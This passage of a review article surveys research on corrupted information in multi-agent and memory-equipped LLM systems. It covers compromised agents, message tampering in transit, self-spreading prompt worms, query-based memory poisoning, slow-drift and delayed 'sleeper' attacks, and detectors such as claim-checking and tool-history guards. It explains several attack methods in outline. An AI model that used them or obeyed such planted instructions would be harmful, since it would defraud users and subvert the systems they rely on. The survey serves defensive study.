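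They also argue that errors become harder to reverse over time. When they intervened at the second step, the team of agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of polluted work, compared with 3.9 when they waited until the sixth. But this measure counts the work done before the intervention, so it would rise with any delay. It shows how much work someone might have to redo, but not whether the agents had become less willing to change their minds.

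### Compromised members and a compromised checker

Jamshidi studied a team whose members had more varied knowledge. Six agents, based on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answered 1,317 factual questions and read one another's answers over five rounds. In one attack, a single compromised agent introduced false claims. In another, two compromised agents made matching false claims. The third attack biased the external checker towards accepting false claims, without compromising any agents.

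Without an attack, the team was right 98.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 78.1% with one compromised agent, 90.3% with two coordinated agents and 75.0% with the compromised checker. The two agents did less damage than the single agent, but they also introduced fewer false claims (2,185 compared with 2,720). The attack on the checker involved 3,140. Accuracy was lower when there were more false claims, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coordination from the effect of volume.

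Between the first two rounds, the rate at which agents adopted false claims rose from 16.7% to 18.1% when the checker was compromised, but fell under the other two attacks. This suggests that the agents could partly correct one another as long as the checker was reliable.

False claims were more common in larger groups and longer discussions. As the group grew from three agents to twelve, false claims rose from 9.4% to 15.7% of all claims, and accuracy fell from 83.6% to 76.8%. With six agents, going from one round of discussion to ten raised the share of false claims from 8.2% to 16.1%. According to the paper, the adversarial conditions stayed the same as the group grew. This could mean that there was still only one compromised agent among twelve, or that the proportion of compromised agents stayed the same, in which case larger groups also contained more of them.

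The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper's tables don't always agree. One gives an accuracy of 90.3% for the attack with two compromised agents, and another gives 81.7%. The paper also lists average cascade sizes of up to 7.6, even though the system has only six agents. The overall pattern is more believable than any single number, especially since several tables show it.

### Messages altered in transit

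An attacker may be able to corrupt a group of agents without compromising any of them. In the payment example, the sub-agent could correctly report that the letter looks suspicious, but the attacker could replace its message before the orchestrator reads it.

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an attack called Agent-in-the-Middle. The attacker controlled only the messages going to one agent. A separate language model read each intercepted message, evaluated how well the attack was going and wrote a new message suited to that agent's role. The agents under attack ran on GPT-4o.

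In one task, the attacker wanted the group to replace each answer to a biology question with the letter four places later in the alphabet. With the AutoGen framework, the attack worked 93.1% of the time in a chain of three agents, but only 43.9% of the time when all three could talk to one another. The last agent in the chain received only information that had passed through the victim, whereas the other agents in the fully connected group still had the original messages and could object.

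This protection depended on the attacked agent's place in the speaking order. The 43.9% success rate is for an attack on the second of the three agents to speak. When He and colleagues attacked the third instead, the rate rose to 95.3%, probably because no agent was left to object before a separate model read the discussion and chose the answer.

The biology task may also make discussion look more protective than it is. The questions had four options, and the altered answers ran from E to H, so they were obviously invalid. In programming tasks, the attacker wanted the group to add a function called "safety_check" that listed the user's files. The rest of the program still worked, and the attack succeeded in 73% to 99% of cases, whatever the topology. A forged account number is more like the extra function than the invalid answers, since it looks normal to anyone without the supplier's records.

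He and colleagues repeated the programming attack on two systems that imitate a software company. In MetaGPT, it succeeded at least 75% of the time, whichever agent they targeted. In ChatDev, it never worked through the chief executive or the product officer, but worked 45% to 69% of the time through the technology officer or the programmer. They attribute the failures to ChatDev's practice of fixing the goal and output of every phase, which left the early agents no opportunity to add code.

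All these attacks sent instructions, so they tested whether agents obeyed a message more than whether they believed it. Authentication would let agents reject altered messages, but it wouldn't help against a genuine member of the group that sends false reports.

### Faulty members

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, studied how well six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o worked when one agent in each was faulty. They either rewrote the agent's role so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted errors into its messages. The other agents didn't know that it was faulty. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging which of two texts was better.

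One faulty agent lowered performance by an average of 23.7% in linear systems, where work passes in one direction. The drop was 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk as equals, and 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where some agents discuss the work and another oversees them. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault. If those figures are right, hierarchical systems may have been no better than flat ones, although both did much better than linear systems.

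The hierarchical systems may have done better because they could compare several versions of an answer, rather than because of the hierarchy itself. Huang and colleagues also attribute the result to this comparison. One of the two hierarchical systems had a judge and two debaters, only one of them faulty, so the judge could compare a bad answer with an independent one. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code, and there was no other version to compare it with. A linear system with two independent coders might do nearly as well, but they didn't test one.

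Programming had the largest average drop, 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation. One wrong line can break a program, while a slightly worse translation still receives most of the marks.

Inserted errors sometimes improved the results, by up to 12.1%. In one example, the inserted mistake was so obvious that another agent asked for a correction, and the faulty agent then fixed both that mistake and an older one that nobody had noticed. Raising the share of wrong lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the performance of three systems, for a similar reason. Small errors can therefore do more harm than large ones. A code comment marking a bug as corrected also led all six systems to accept code that was still wrong.

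Longer conversations didn't seem to help. In one two-agent system with inserted errors, discussions that ended in working code averaged 8.9 turns, and those that failed averaged 11.6. Harder problems probably take longer and fail more often, so this doesn't mean the extra turns did harm.

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. One added a line to each agent's role telling it to challenge the messages it receives. The other added an agent that inspected every message and corrected mistakes. A faulty coder reduced a linear system's programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. The instruction raised it to 70.7, the extra agent to 74.4, and both together to 75.0.

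The instruction worked nearly as well as the extra agent and takes almost no extra computation. But as in the experiments on mathematics traces, the agents could check the work themselves, which they couldn't do if they were given a false account number.

### Text that makes its readers pass it on

In the examples so far, false text has spread because agents used it in their work, but an attacker can also write text that tells each agent that reads it to copy it, an idea that was prominent in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a project called Morris II, which built such a message for email assistants. It contained text meant to override the assistant's rules, an instruction to reproduce the message, and a harmful task. The assistant stored the email, retrieved it later when drafting a reply, and copied the message into the reply.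 Over 20 hops, assistants using Claude 3.5 Sonnet both copied the message and carried out the task almost every time, while the success rate with Gemini 1.5 Pro was 64%.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Prompt Infection, an early project, with showing that malicious instructions can spread through direct messages between models. Agent Smith, another early project, used a single image to spread harmful behaviour among agents that could read images. These attacks relied partly on software that stored incoming material word for word, so the attacks didn't need to make the model save it.

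In later tests, the attack still worked on some newer models. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source agent with tens of thousands of active installations, on an isolated network. An attack counted as successful only if the agent wrote the attacker's text into its own configuration file, carried out the harmful task after a restart and passed the text on. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The attacker could try up to three times per trial, and repeated attempts raised the success rate. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate was 54% after the first attempt and 78% after the last.

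The attack spread furthest when models didn't have to rewrite it. Zhang and colleagues followed it for up to five hops, and it travelled an average of 4.8 hops in add-on packages, which carry the text unchanged, compared with 3.0 in direct messages. As each model rewrote the message, a "Coordinator directive" could become a "Peer suggestion", and the instructions grew vaguer. A false account number might survive rewriting better, because an agent has to copy only a few digits. OpenClaw's existing sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations that the researchers examined had the necessary controls switched on.

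In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), the agents had to persuade one another. The researchers gave one of six coding agents a cause to promote, such as whale welfare or the supremacy of AI over humans, and allowed it only to send messages. They improved the wording over many generations by having a language model vary it and keeping the versions that spread best. An agent counted as infected only if its notes at the end clearly advocated the cause.

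The AI supremacy message spread among agents based on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not among those based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes spread more widely, and one of them, whale welfare, came to dominate a team of Haiku agents. A model's refusal to spread harmful ideas therefore does not reliably predict how it will treat a false claim that looks harmless, and the forged letter is closer to that kind of claim.

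Even the successful messages rarely spread far when the first agent could reach only one other. The second agent might adopt the cause but fail to convince the rest. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) points out that each cause also needed its own specially evolved text, so this kind of attack takes a lot of resources.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions made the agents almost immune to such ideas. *EVOMAL* (2026) reports a similar result for coding agents, which copied infected add-ons in 20% to 42% of cases without a warning, depending on the model, and in at most 1.8% with a four-line warning. Both warnings named a recognisable kind of text, so a warning may not work as well against a forged business record, which has nothing to mark it as forged.

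### When voting and debate help

The calculation of how many neighbours an agent needs assumed that voters make independent mistakes. If five agents are each wrong 20% of the time, a majority of them will be wrong only about 6% of the time under that assumption, but 20% of the time if they always make the same mistake. Even when mistakes are independent, a vote can be worse than a single agent. If a good forgery fools each of the five agents 60% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 68% of the time.

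Most real groups fall somewhere between complete independence and identical mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the variance of the error. For K judges with error rate ε and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, it is

(1/K) ε(1 − ε) [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, the variance keeps shrinking as judges join, but if ρ is 0.5, it never falls below half the variance of a single judge. A thousand such judges would therefore reduce the variance slightly less than two independent ones would. In the study, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

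Debate lets agents explain their answers to one another before they vote. In the standard procedure described in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), each agent answers alone, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and then answers again. After several rounds, the group adopts the majority answer. Ideally, an agent with the right answer persuades the rest, but a confident agent with the wrong answer can also persuade them.

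*Debate or Vote* (2025) models this exchange mathematically, with each agent adjusting its beliefs according to how many of its neighbours gave each answer. The average accuracy then forms a martingale, meaning that its expected value in the next round equals its current value. Accuracy can rise or fall in individual debates, but on average the discussion doesn't improve on a vote on the first answers. This seems right for agents that only count opinions. A real debate could do better if an agent points to a mistake or a document that the others can check, as in the programming tasks.

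*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tested groups of three agents and found that debate did little better than a majority vote over their first answers. The most consistent effect of debate was to increase agreement on wrong answers. Debate also made the agents more likely to be right or wrong together, so unanimity after a debate is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than unanimity before it. In SLMJury's tests, no debating group did better than its strongest member. The agents only had to judge whether an answer was correct, which gave them little to discuss, and the study notes that debate can help with more open-ended questions.

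A vote can also discard the right answer when only a minority of agents has it. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), majority voting after debate was right 74.3% of the time. A hypothetical perfect selector that sided with the correct minority whenever there was one would have been right 84.3% of the time, so the vote discarded a correct answer in about 10% of cases. An orchestrator that receives only the winning answer can't tell that the agents had disagreed.

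Jamshidi's results offer little support for the common suggestion that using different models makes errors more independent. In groups of six identical agents, 14.8% of claims were false with GPT-5.3, 10.4% with Qwen and 8.8% with DeepSeek, an average of 11.3%. In a group with two agents of each model, 11.8% were false, which is close to that average, so mixing the models had no visible benefit.

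Agents that run on different models can still rely on the same bad source. When Yu and colleagues corrupted the input that all their agents shared, accuracy fell far more than when they corrupted one agent. A vote on the supplier's account number would be more useful if one agent read the letter, another checked last year's payments and a third looked up the supplier's phone number in an old contract, even if all three ran on the same model.

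## Experiments on memory, where a corrupted output is stored and used later

Suppose the orchestrator pays the timber supplier's invoice in March, and a model writes a note about the finished job: "Timber supplier: account ends 4471, updated 3 March." In June, an employee asks for another payment. The software searches the agent's memory for notes that resemble the request and puts this one in the agent's context. By then someone may have deleted the forged letter, and the June session contains no mention of it, so the agent sees only a note from its own records, apparently about a job that went well.

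Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this cycle with two operations. If τₜ is the full record of session t and Mₜ is the memory after that session, then

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where U stands for whatever the software does when it writes to memory, such as extracting facts or merging new notes with old ones. Before each session, a search ρ picks out material relevant to the user's request xₜ:

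cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The agent works from cₜ and xₜ, so a false claim from March does harm in June only if U preserves it, ρ retrieves it and the agent acts on it. If the probabilities of these steps are 0.98, 0.7 and 0.5, each given the steps before it, the attack works about 34% of the time, so a high storage rate alone is a poor measure of the danger.

*MemHarmBench* (2026) points out that neither operation has to record where a claim came from, so an agent can keep following an outsider's instruction after the original content is gone. Even a defence designed to track sources can lose them. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested FIDES, which labels untrusted data but keeps the labels only while a session is running. In 101 of 110 cases, the label had disappeared when an agent retrieved the text in a later session, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

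### Planting a memory by asking questions

Early work on memory poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that an ordinary user could plant false records just by asking questions. Their attack, MINJA, works only if all users share the agent's memory, as the staff of a hospital might. The agent stores past questions with its reasoning, and uses the most similar ones as worked examples when it answers a new question.

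The attacker may want the agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. The attacker asks a normal question about A and tells the agent to look under B's number because A's data is now there. The agent complies, and the software stores the exchange. The attacker then asks similar questions, shortening the added explanation each time. The earlier records serve as examples, so the agent keeps making the switch as the explanation disappears. Eventually the memory contains an innocent-looking question about A, followed by reasoning that switches to B. When a doctor asks about A, the search finds this record and the agent imitates it.

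Dong and colleagues tested this attack on agents for medical records, online shopping and general questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the agent produced the attacker's reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's own queries, each counted as a successful injection, and for 76.8% of a victim's later test queries. The second figure ranged from 57.0% to 98.9% across agents and datasets.

The conditions favoured the attacker because none of the genuine queries concerned the patient, drug, product or term under attack. Dong and colleagues mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 genuine ones, so a search for patient A would find mostly the attacker's records. Raising the number of unrelated genuine queries from 25 to 100 cut the success rate on one hospital dataset from 68.9% to 31.1%, but barely changed the rate for the shopping agent, which stayed at about 98%.

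In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) call these conditions idealised. They cite MINJA's success rates as over 95% for injection and over 70% for the attack, consistent with the averages above. In their own test on a health-records agent with an empty memory, the attack worked 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six correct records, two of them about the patient under attack, the rates fell to about 7% and 0%.

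The rates rose again, to 38% and 27%, when the attacker sent four queries instead of two and the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three. The memory held six genuine records and four planted ones, so the agent was probably reading nearly all of it for each question.

The test was small, with one pair of patients and one question. The agent's search also compared texts character by character, which favoured genuine records that named only patient A over planted ones that named both patients. Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack. That may be true for a patient with a long history, but the total size of the memory matters less than how many genuine records compete to answer the same question. A new supplier with a single note on file, for example, would have little protection, however large the company's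 memory was. Ahad and colleagues report that in *MemoryGraft* (2025), an attack that plants false records of past experience, about 10 bad records among 110 led to harmful retrieval about 48% of the time.

### Storage, retrieval and action in current systems

Yang and colleagues tested more recent models and measured each stage separately. Their agent did a series of tasks in office administration, travel, banking or workplace messaging. Each task started with a fresh context, and one of five memory systems carried information between tasks. In the first session, the researchers added an instruction to one tool result, such as an order to send $10 to the attacker's account, and they tampered with nothing after that.

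The table gives results for GPT-5.6-Luna. A second model had refined the instruction's wording for each memory system, using trial runs on separate tasks.

| Memory system | Agent obeyed in the first session | Memory kept the instruction | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions in which the agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 98% | 93% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 100% | 31% | 9% |
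| Letta | 26% | 96% | 72% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 77% | 72% | 21% |
| Memora | 25% | 99% | 93% | 30% |

Graphiti always stored the instruction but rarely retrieved it. It stores whole sessions, but its search returns short facts about how people and things are related, which often omit the instruction. Mem0 has a model extract facts from each session, which probably explains why it sometimes failed to store the instruction.

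With all five systems, the agent obeyed more often in later sessions than when it first read the instruction, so a test that stopped after the first session would have made the attack look much weaker. The difference arose partly because the second model had refined the wording to work in later sessions. With unrefined wording, the agent obeyed more often in the first session, and the rate in later sessions was only 8% to 21%.

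When an agent obeys the instruction, a record of its actions can enter memory as a new entry containing the same instruction. With A-MEM and the refined wording, 63% of the sessions that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one of these later copies, and 13% retrieved only later copies, so deleting the original entry would not have removed the problem. Yang and colleagues also suggest that several entries containing the same instruction may make it look like an established practice.

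Retrieval didn't guarantee obedience. When GLM-5.3-Flash used Letta, every later session retrieved the instruction, but the agent obeyed in only 15% of them.

A fuller memory weakened the attack, as Sunil and colleagues also found. Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory before the attack and then had the agent switch between kinds of task. The agent obeyed the attacker in at most 5.3% of later sessions, and never with Letta. But with Memora it still obeyed at least once in 45% of runs, and a single unauthorised payment may be enough for the attacker.

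All of these attacks were prompt injections rather than false facts.

### False facts that arrive by email

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) includes attacks much closer to the forged letter. The attacker sends an email or calendar invitation to someone whose assistant reads incoming messages and saves what it learns. In one email, the attacker writes that a colleague's address has changed. When the user later asks the assistant to write to that colleague, the assistant sends the message to the attacker.

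Torres and colleagues tested 16 such attacks on five memory systems, using GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash and the older Llama 3.1 8B. The false information entered memory about 98% of the time, and the activation rate, or how often a planted memory changed the assistant's behaviour, averaged about 60%. This activation rate is higher than those in MemoryDojo partly because Torres and colleagues followed each attack with a request that it was designed to exploit, whereas Yang and colleagues counted every later task, relevant or not. The assistants' memories also covered only five simulated working days, so the false information competed with few other memories.

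The memory system ExpeL had the lowest activation rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. It stores examples of how the agent completed past tasks, and Torres and colleagues think the agent treats these as less authoritative than stored facts. However, a standard prompt injection worked 92% of the time on ExpeL and almost never on most of the other systems.

#### Deciding what to remember

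Torres and colleagues also built a defence, AM-Sentry, in which a model judges each item before the agent saves it. The middle of its three levels works from four scores between 0 and 1. Let u be the item's future usefulness and r its reliability. Let t be its type, from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction, and o its origin, from 0 for an unknown source to 1 for the user. The defence calculates

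U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t(1 − o)

and saves the item if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

The formula has an obvious gap. If the judge classes the forged account number as a fact, t is 0, so V is 0 whoever sent it. If the judge also rates the number as essential for future payments, U is at least 0.6 even with a reliability rating of zero, so the defence would save it. In the tests, this level still admitted 70% to 84% of the attacks with Gemini, and at best 71% with GPT-5.4-mini.

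The strictest level did much better. One judge answers seven questions about each item, including whether it contradicts existing memories, and a second judge checks for signs that the item manipulated the first. This level admitted an average of 15% of attacks with the three newer models, but 77% with Llama, which handled the longer checklist poorly. When the defence also screened memories at retrieval, the overall attack success rate fell below 12% with the newer models and to 20% with Llama.

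The defence made the assistant only slightly less useful. For A-MEM, a score comparing the assistant's answers with reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 in most cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. The test included changed deadlines and contact details, so rejecting genuine updates would have lowered the score. But an average over many questions could hide a few important rejections. The attackers in this test also didn't know about the defence, and a fraudster who did could write the email with the seven questions in mind.

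Sunil and colleagues had less success with their own defence, which gives each candidate memory a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, so the agent learned nothing. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with perfect scores, and 54 of the 82 were attacks. The score seems to have measured the model's confidence, which a well-written false memory can raise as easily as a true one.

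Access to the correct information may protect an agent more than judging its memories does. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford course project, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that became good at planting false memories and getting the agent to retrieve them. The agent could also look up the true value with a tool, and it often saw the false memory but still gave the true answer.

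### Effects that appear days later

Checking each new memory separately can fail even if every individual judgement is sensible. *MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) reports that such checks let through records that look harmless but later do damage in combination, or when a particular trigger appears. For example, a system might store one note that messages from J. Reed come from the finance department, and another that finance may approve new accounts by message. Neither note looks dangerous alone, but together they let J. Reed approve a fraudulent account.

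An attacker can also make a harmful change in small steps. Suppose an agent's notes record a £1,000 limit on payments without approval, and an attacker gets the agent to raise the limit by 5% on 15 occasions, to about £2,080. A check that flags any single rise above 10% would miss every step, but one that flags any limit more than 10% above the original would catch the second.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary that examined 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. The attacks fell into four families: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow drift and backdoor triggers in particular could evade evaluations that looked only at individual steps, because their effects didn't show until later interactions.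 The researcher compares this to slipping a line into an employee's notebook saying that a certain person's requests are already approved, which has no effect until that person makes a request.

According to Techno-Science, researchers ran eight virtual worlds for 16 days, each with ten agents that could use tools, talk to one another and keep memories. The researchers hid malicious instructions in content, introduced false information and left agents' private memories where others could read them. None of the eight worlds properly resisted all three attacks.

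Some agents recognised dangerous content and warned their neighbours about it, but then kept interacting with it. Some of the malicious instructions also ended up in memory. In one case, agents consulted a malicious web address again about 46 hours after the attack, so someone checking just after the attack could have concluded that the danger had passed. In every world affected by the false information, some agents acted on it or posted about it before verifying it.

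The 46-hour delay is a single case from worlds the researchers designed to expose weaknesses, so we can't infer from it how common long delays are. The delay also has no obvious upper limit, because a planted memory can remain until the software deletes it, and it takes effect when a request resembles it closely enough. *Hidden in Memory* calls a delayed attack "sleeper memory poisoning" when the planted memory is a fabricated claim about the user.

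### Mistaking a poisoned memory for a faulty model

When a planted memory eventually does harm, investigators may see only a model that has broken a rule. Ahad and colleagues imagine a company whose agents start putting customer numbers in board reports, against its privacy rules. The company retrains the model, but the problem returns because the cause is a false policy document that someone uploaded to the agents' shared memory months earlier.

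The researchers tested this with three agents that retrieved policies, summarised them and wrote a report. They wrote or generated 70 false policies that seemed to require a forbidden identifier, and compared the agents' behaviour with and without each one. The 65 policies that passed two specialised safety filters and had some effect raised the violation rate by an average of 69 percentage points with gpt-oss-20b and 51 with Mistral-7B. All five models tested were small and open, with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

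The agents' reports also went back into the shared memory. In longer tests with 14 of the most effective false policies, the share of outputs that obeyed the real rules fell to 19% of its starting level within five sessions and stayed there. It didn't fall in comparison runs without a false policy.

Ahad and colleagues applied three existing methods for explaining agent failures to 64 cases to see whether an investigator would find the cause. The abstract says the attribution system attributed every failure to the model, but only one method did. Another attributed 32 cases to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. The best method therefore found the cause in 50% of cases, close to the 53.5% that these methods achieve on ordinary failures. The abstract's claim that four safety filters detected nothing is also too strong, since two general-purpose filters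 flagged 20% and 30% of the final reports.

Ahad and colleagues also prove that session logs can't always resolve the confusion, because a misaligned model with a clean memory could produce the same logs as a sound model with a poisoned one. The proof is correct, but it applies only to an investigator who examines the logs and the model and never tests the memory. In 59 of the 65 valid cases, the agent's reasoning cited the false policy as its authority, which would give an investigator a good reason to ask who uploaded it.

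Removing the document and running the task again can separate the two explanations. Ahad and colleagues did this with one memory entry at a time, starting with those the agents retrieved most often. The method identified the false policy in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarms in 14 cases without an attack. In the other three, gpt-oss-20b kept including patient identifiers after the researchers removed the policy, apparently because it had learned to do so from clinical terms in earlier outputs. It therefore makes sense to test the memory before retraining the model. The method would be much slower if several entries caused the failure only in combination, because the number of combinations to test grows very quickly.

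### Unsafe advice with good quality scores

Corrupted data can also affect a long conversation without anyone noticing. *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026) replayed 23-turn financial-advice conversations with ten clients on seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one version, the agent's tools returned correct market data. In the other, they reversed the risk ratings, so that a speculative stock rated 5 appeared as a safe 1, and supplied misleading headlines and figures to match.

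With corrupted data, 65% to 93% of turns included at least one stock too risky for the client, depending on the model. The rate was already 46% to 78% with correct data, partly because there were only ten stocks to choose from and a single unsuitable stock was enough for a turn to count. No agent explicitly questioned the tools' reliability in the 1,563 turns with corrupted data. Claude noticed the reversed ratings in about 5 of 230 turns but still accepted the tool's figures.

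A standard measure of recommendation quality hardly changed. It gives each recommended stock an expert rating, rel(k), where k is the stock's position in the list, and gives less weight to lower positions:

DCG = Σₖ rel(k) / log₂(k + 1)

Dividing by the best possible total gives a score called NDCG. With corrupted data, this score was 99% to 125% of its value with correct data. The expert ratings were the same for every client, so the agent could replace a safe stock with an equally rated risky one without lowering its score. When Wu and colleagues set rel(k) to zero for any stock that exceeded the client's risk limit, the score fell to between 51% and 74% of its value with correct data.

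Corrupted memory affected the agents' recommendations less than corrupted data did. The agents kept a short profile of each client's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and recent recommendations, which corrupted data could alter. When Claude received corrupted data but its memory was kept clean, 94.8% of turns still included an unsuitable stock, compared with 92.6% under the full attack. Corrupted memory alone changed the recommendations about half as much as the full attack did. In 69 of 70 conversations, the first unsuitable recommendation came in the first turn, before memory could have had any effect. An agent that keeps longer notes might depend on them more.

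Wu and colleagues conclude that checking tool data when it arrives would be more valuable here than auditing memory. A simple comparison with known risk ratings caught every reversal but missed changes of a single point on the five-point scale, which still altered the recommendations 61% as much as the full attack did. Misleading headlines also changed the recommendations when every number was correct, and a check on the numbers cannot detect them.

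## Tests of detectors that look for corrupted messages

Models seldom notice tampering with their own reasoning unless asked, so many researchers use a separate detector. In the payment example, a detector could examine the claim about the account number, the history of the tool that supplied it, the pattern of messages in the group, or the internal activations of the model that wrote the report. After the money is sent, a different kind of program can search the logs for the step that introduced the error.

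A detector can let a forged account number through, or it can stop a payment to a supplier who really did change banks. Papers tend to emphasise the first error, but the second often determines whether anyone keeps the detector switched on. Test results also depend on whether the attacker knew about the detector, because an attacker who can try messages against it will probably find some that pass.

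### Checking claims one at a time

Xie and colleagues, who planted single errors in six agent frameworks, also built a defence that reads each message before the next agent receives it. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to check separately. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of claims that the defence has already confirmed, and gives it one of three labels:

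- Green: the record supports the claim, so it goes through.
- Red: the record contradicts the claim, so the defence returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite.
- Yellow: the record neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

The defence's three settings treat yellow claims differently. "Speed" passes them on tagged as uncertain. "Balanced" checks only those from influential agents, such as those that summarise or decide. "Strict" checks all of them by searching a knowledge base for evidence and asking GPT-4o-mini to judge it. If an author keeps repeating a red claim, the defence eventually removes the claim and sends the rest of the message.

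The claim that the supplier's account ends in 4471 would be marked yellow if the record contained nothing about the supplier's bank. If the record contained last year's account number, the claim could well be marked red, but so could a true claim that the supplier had changed accounts.

Xie and colleagues tested the defence on three frameworks, using the same kinds of bare and framed claims as in their attacks. They compared it with self-reflection, in which agents review their own messages, and with two existing kinds of guard. AGrail checks whole messages against safety criteria, and a control-flow guard checks which agents may hand work to which others. The third column below leaves out the bare claims, which mostly fail even without a defence.

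| Defence | Runs with no false claim in the final result | Same, framed claims only | Runs with a usable result and no false claim | Tokens per such run | Seconds per such run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 6% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 86% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 90% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 69% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
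| Control-flow guard | 76% | 68% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

According to the paper's abstract, the defence prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs, but 89% is the average for the Speed setting. In the worst combination, LangGraph on the Speed setting with claims framed as policy, only 58% of runs ended without the false claim. AGrail and the control-flow guard also kept the claim out of most final results, but they usually left no usable result.

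The Strict setting used 2.7 times as many tokens as the Speed setting and raised the share of usable, clean results by 5 percentage points. The extra checking didn't help when the claims were presented as security fixes on LangGraph, where each of the three settings kept them out of 77% of runs.

Blocking was essential to the defence. When the researchers left the checks running but removed the defence's ability to hold back or return messages, only 3% of runs ended clean, compared with 2% without any defence. Since Speed doesn't verify yellow claims, its good results suggest that the false claims often contradicted something already in the record. The defence would probably do worse on a subject the record doesn't cover.

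The results provide little evidence about false alarms, because every defended run included an attack. A separate test of the small comparison model found that it labelled 2.3% of unsupported claims green. The reported percentages fit a test set of 52 claims, 44 of them unsupported. In that case the model wrongly passed only one unsupported claim, but it recognised only four of the eight supported ones. Many true claims would then turn yellow, and Strict would have to check them.

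The attackers wrote persuasive messages but didn't adapt them to the defence, and Xie and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. An attacker who knew how the defence worked could avoid contradicting the record, or split a falsehood across several claims that each look harmless.

### Judging a tool by its whole history

Some attacks contain no false claim for a detector to find until the final call. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) study cognitive poisoning in the narrow sense, where a tool that has earned an agent's trust does harm only when that call meets a hidden condition. One of their examples is a search tool that can export and cross-check results. The malicious version works normally until a call asks for an export with cross-checking and citations switched off, and also contains one of two ordinary-looking search settings.

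TRUST-BENCH, built to study such attacks, is a set of 1,970 episodes adapted from five existing collections of agent tasks. In each episode, an agent makes three exploratory calls to a tool and then proposes a final one. The malicious episodes have matched safe controls with the same task and interface, but in the controls the final call includes the safeguard that the malicious call omits. Two people independently reviewed the original pairs and agreed on whether to keep a pair 94.7% of the time.

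The detector VISTA-Guard summarises each episode before judging it. It counts signs in the exploratory calls, such as warnings, mismatched results and objects with the wrong identifier, and records the settings of the final call, including any that disable a check. A fine-tuned language model reads this summary and scores two labels, high risk and low risk. VISTA-Guard rejects the final call if the probability of high risk exceeds a threshold chosen on the training data.

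Both parts of the summary, the final settings and the history, seem to matter. With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the detector rejected 89% of normal calls when given only the final settings, 41% when given only the history, and 19% when given both.

#### The penalty score

Yan and colleagues combine the two kinds of error into one score. Let AMR be the percentage of malicious calls that the detector accepts, and RNR the percentage of normal calls that it rejects. The score averages the percentages of correct decisions on malicious and normal calls, then subtracts a penalty for each kind of error:

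½[(100 − AMR) + (100 − RNR)] − 1.5 AMR − RNR = 100 − 2 AMR − 1.5 RNR

Negative values count as zero. The best version of VISTA-Guard, which uses Mistral-7B, accepted 4.2% of malicious calls and rejected 5.0% of normal ones, so its score is

100 − 2 × 4.2 − 1.5 × 5.0 = 84.1

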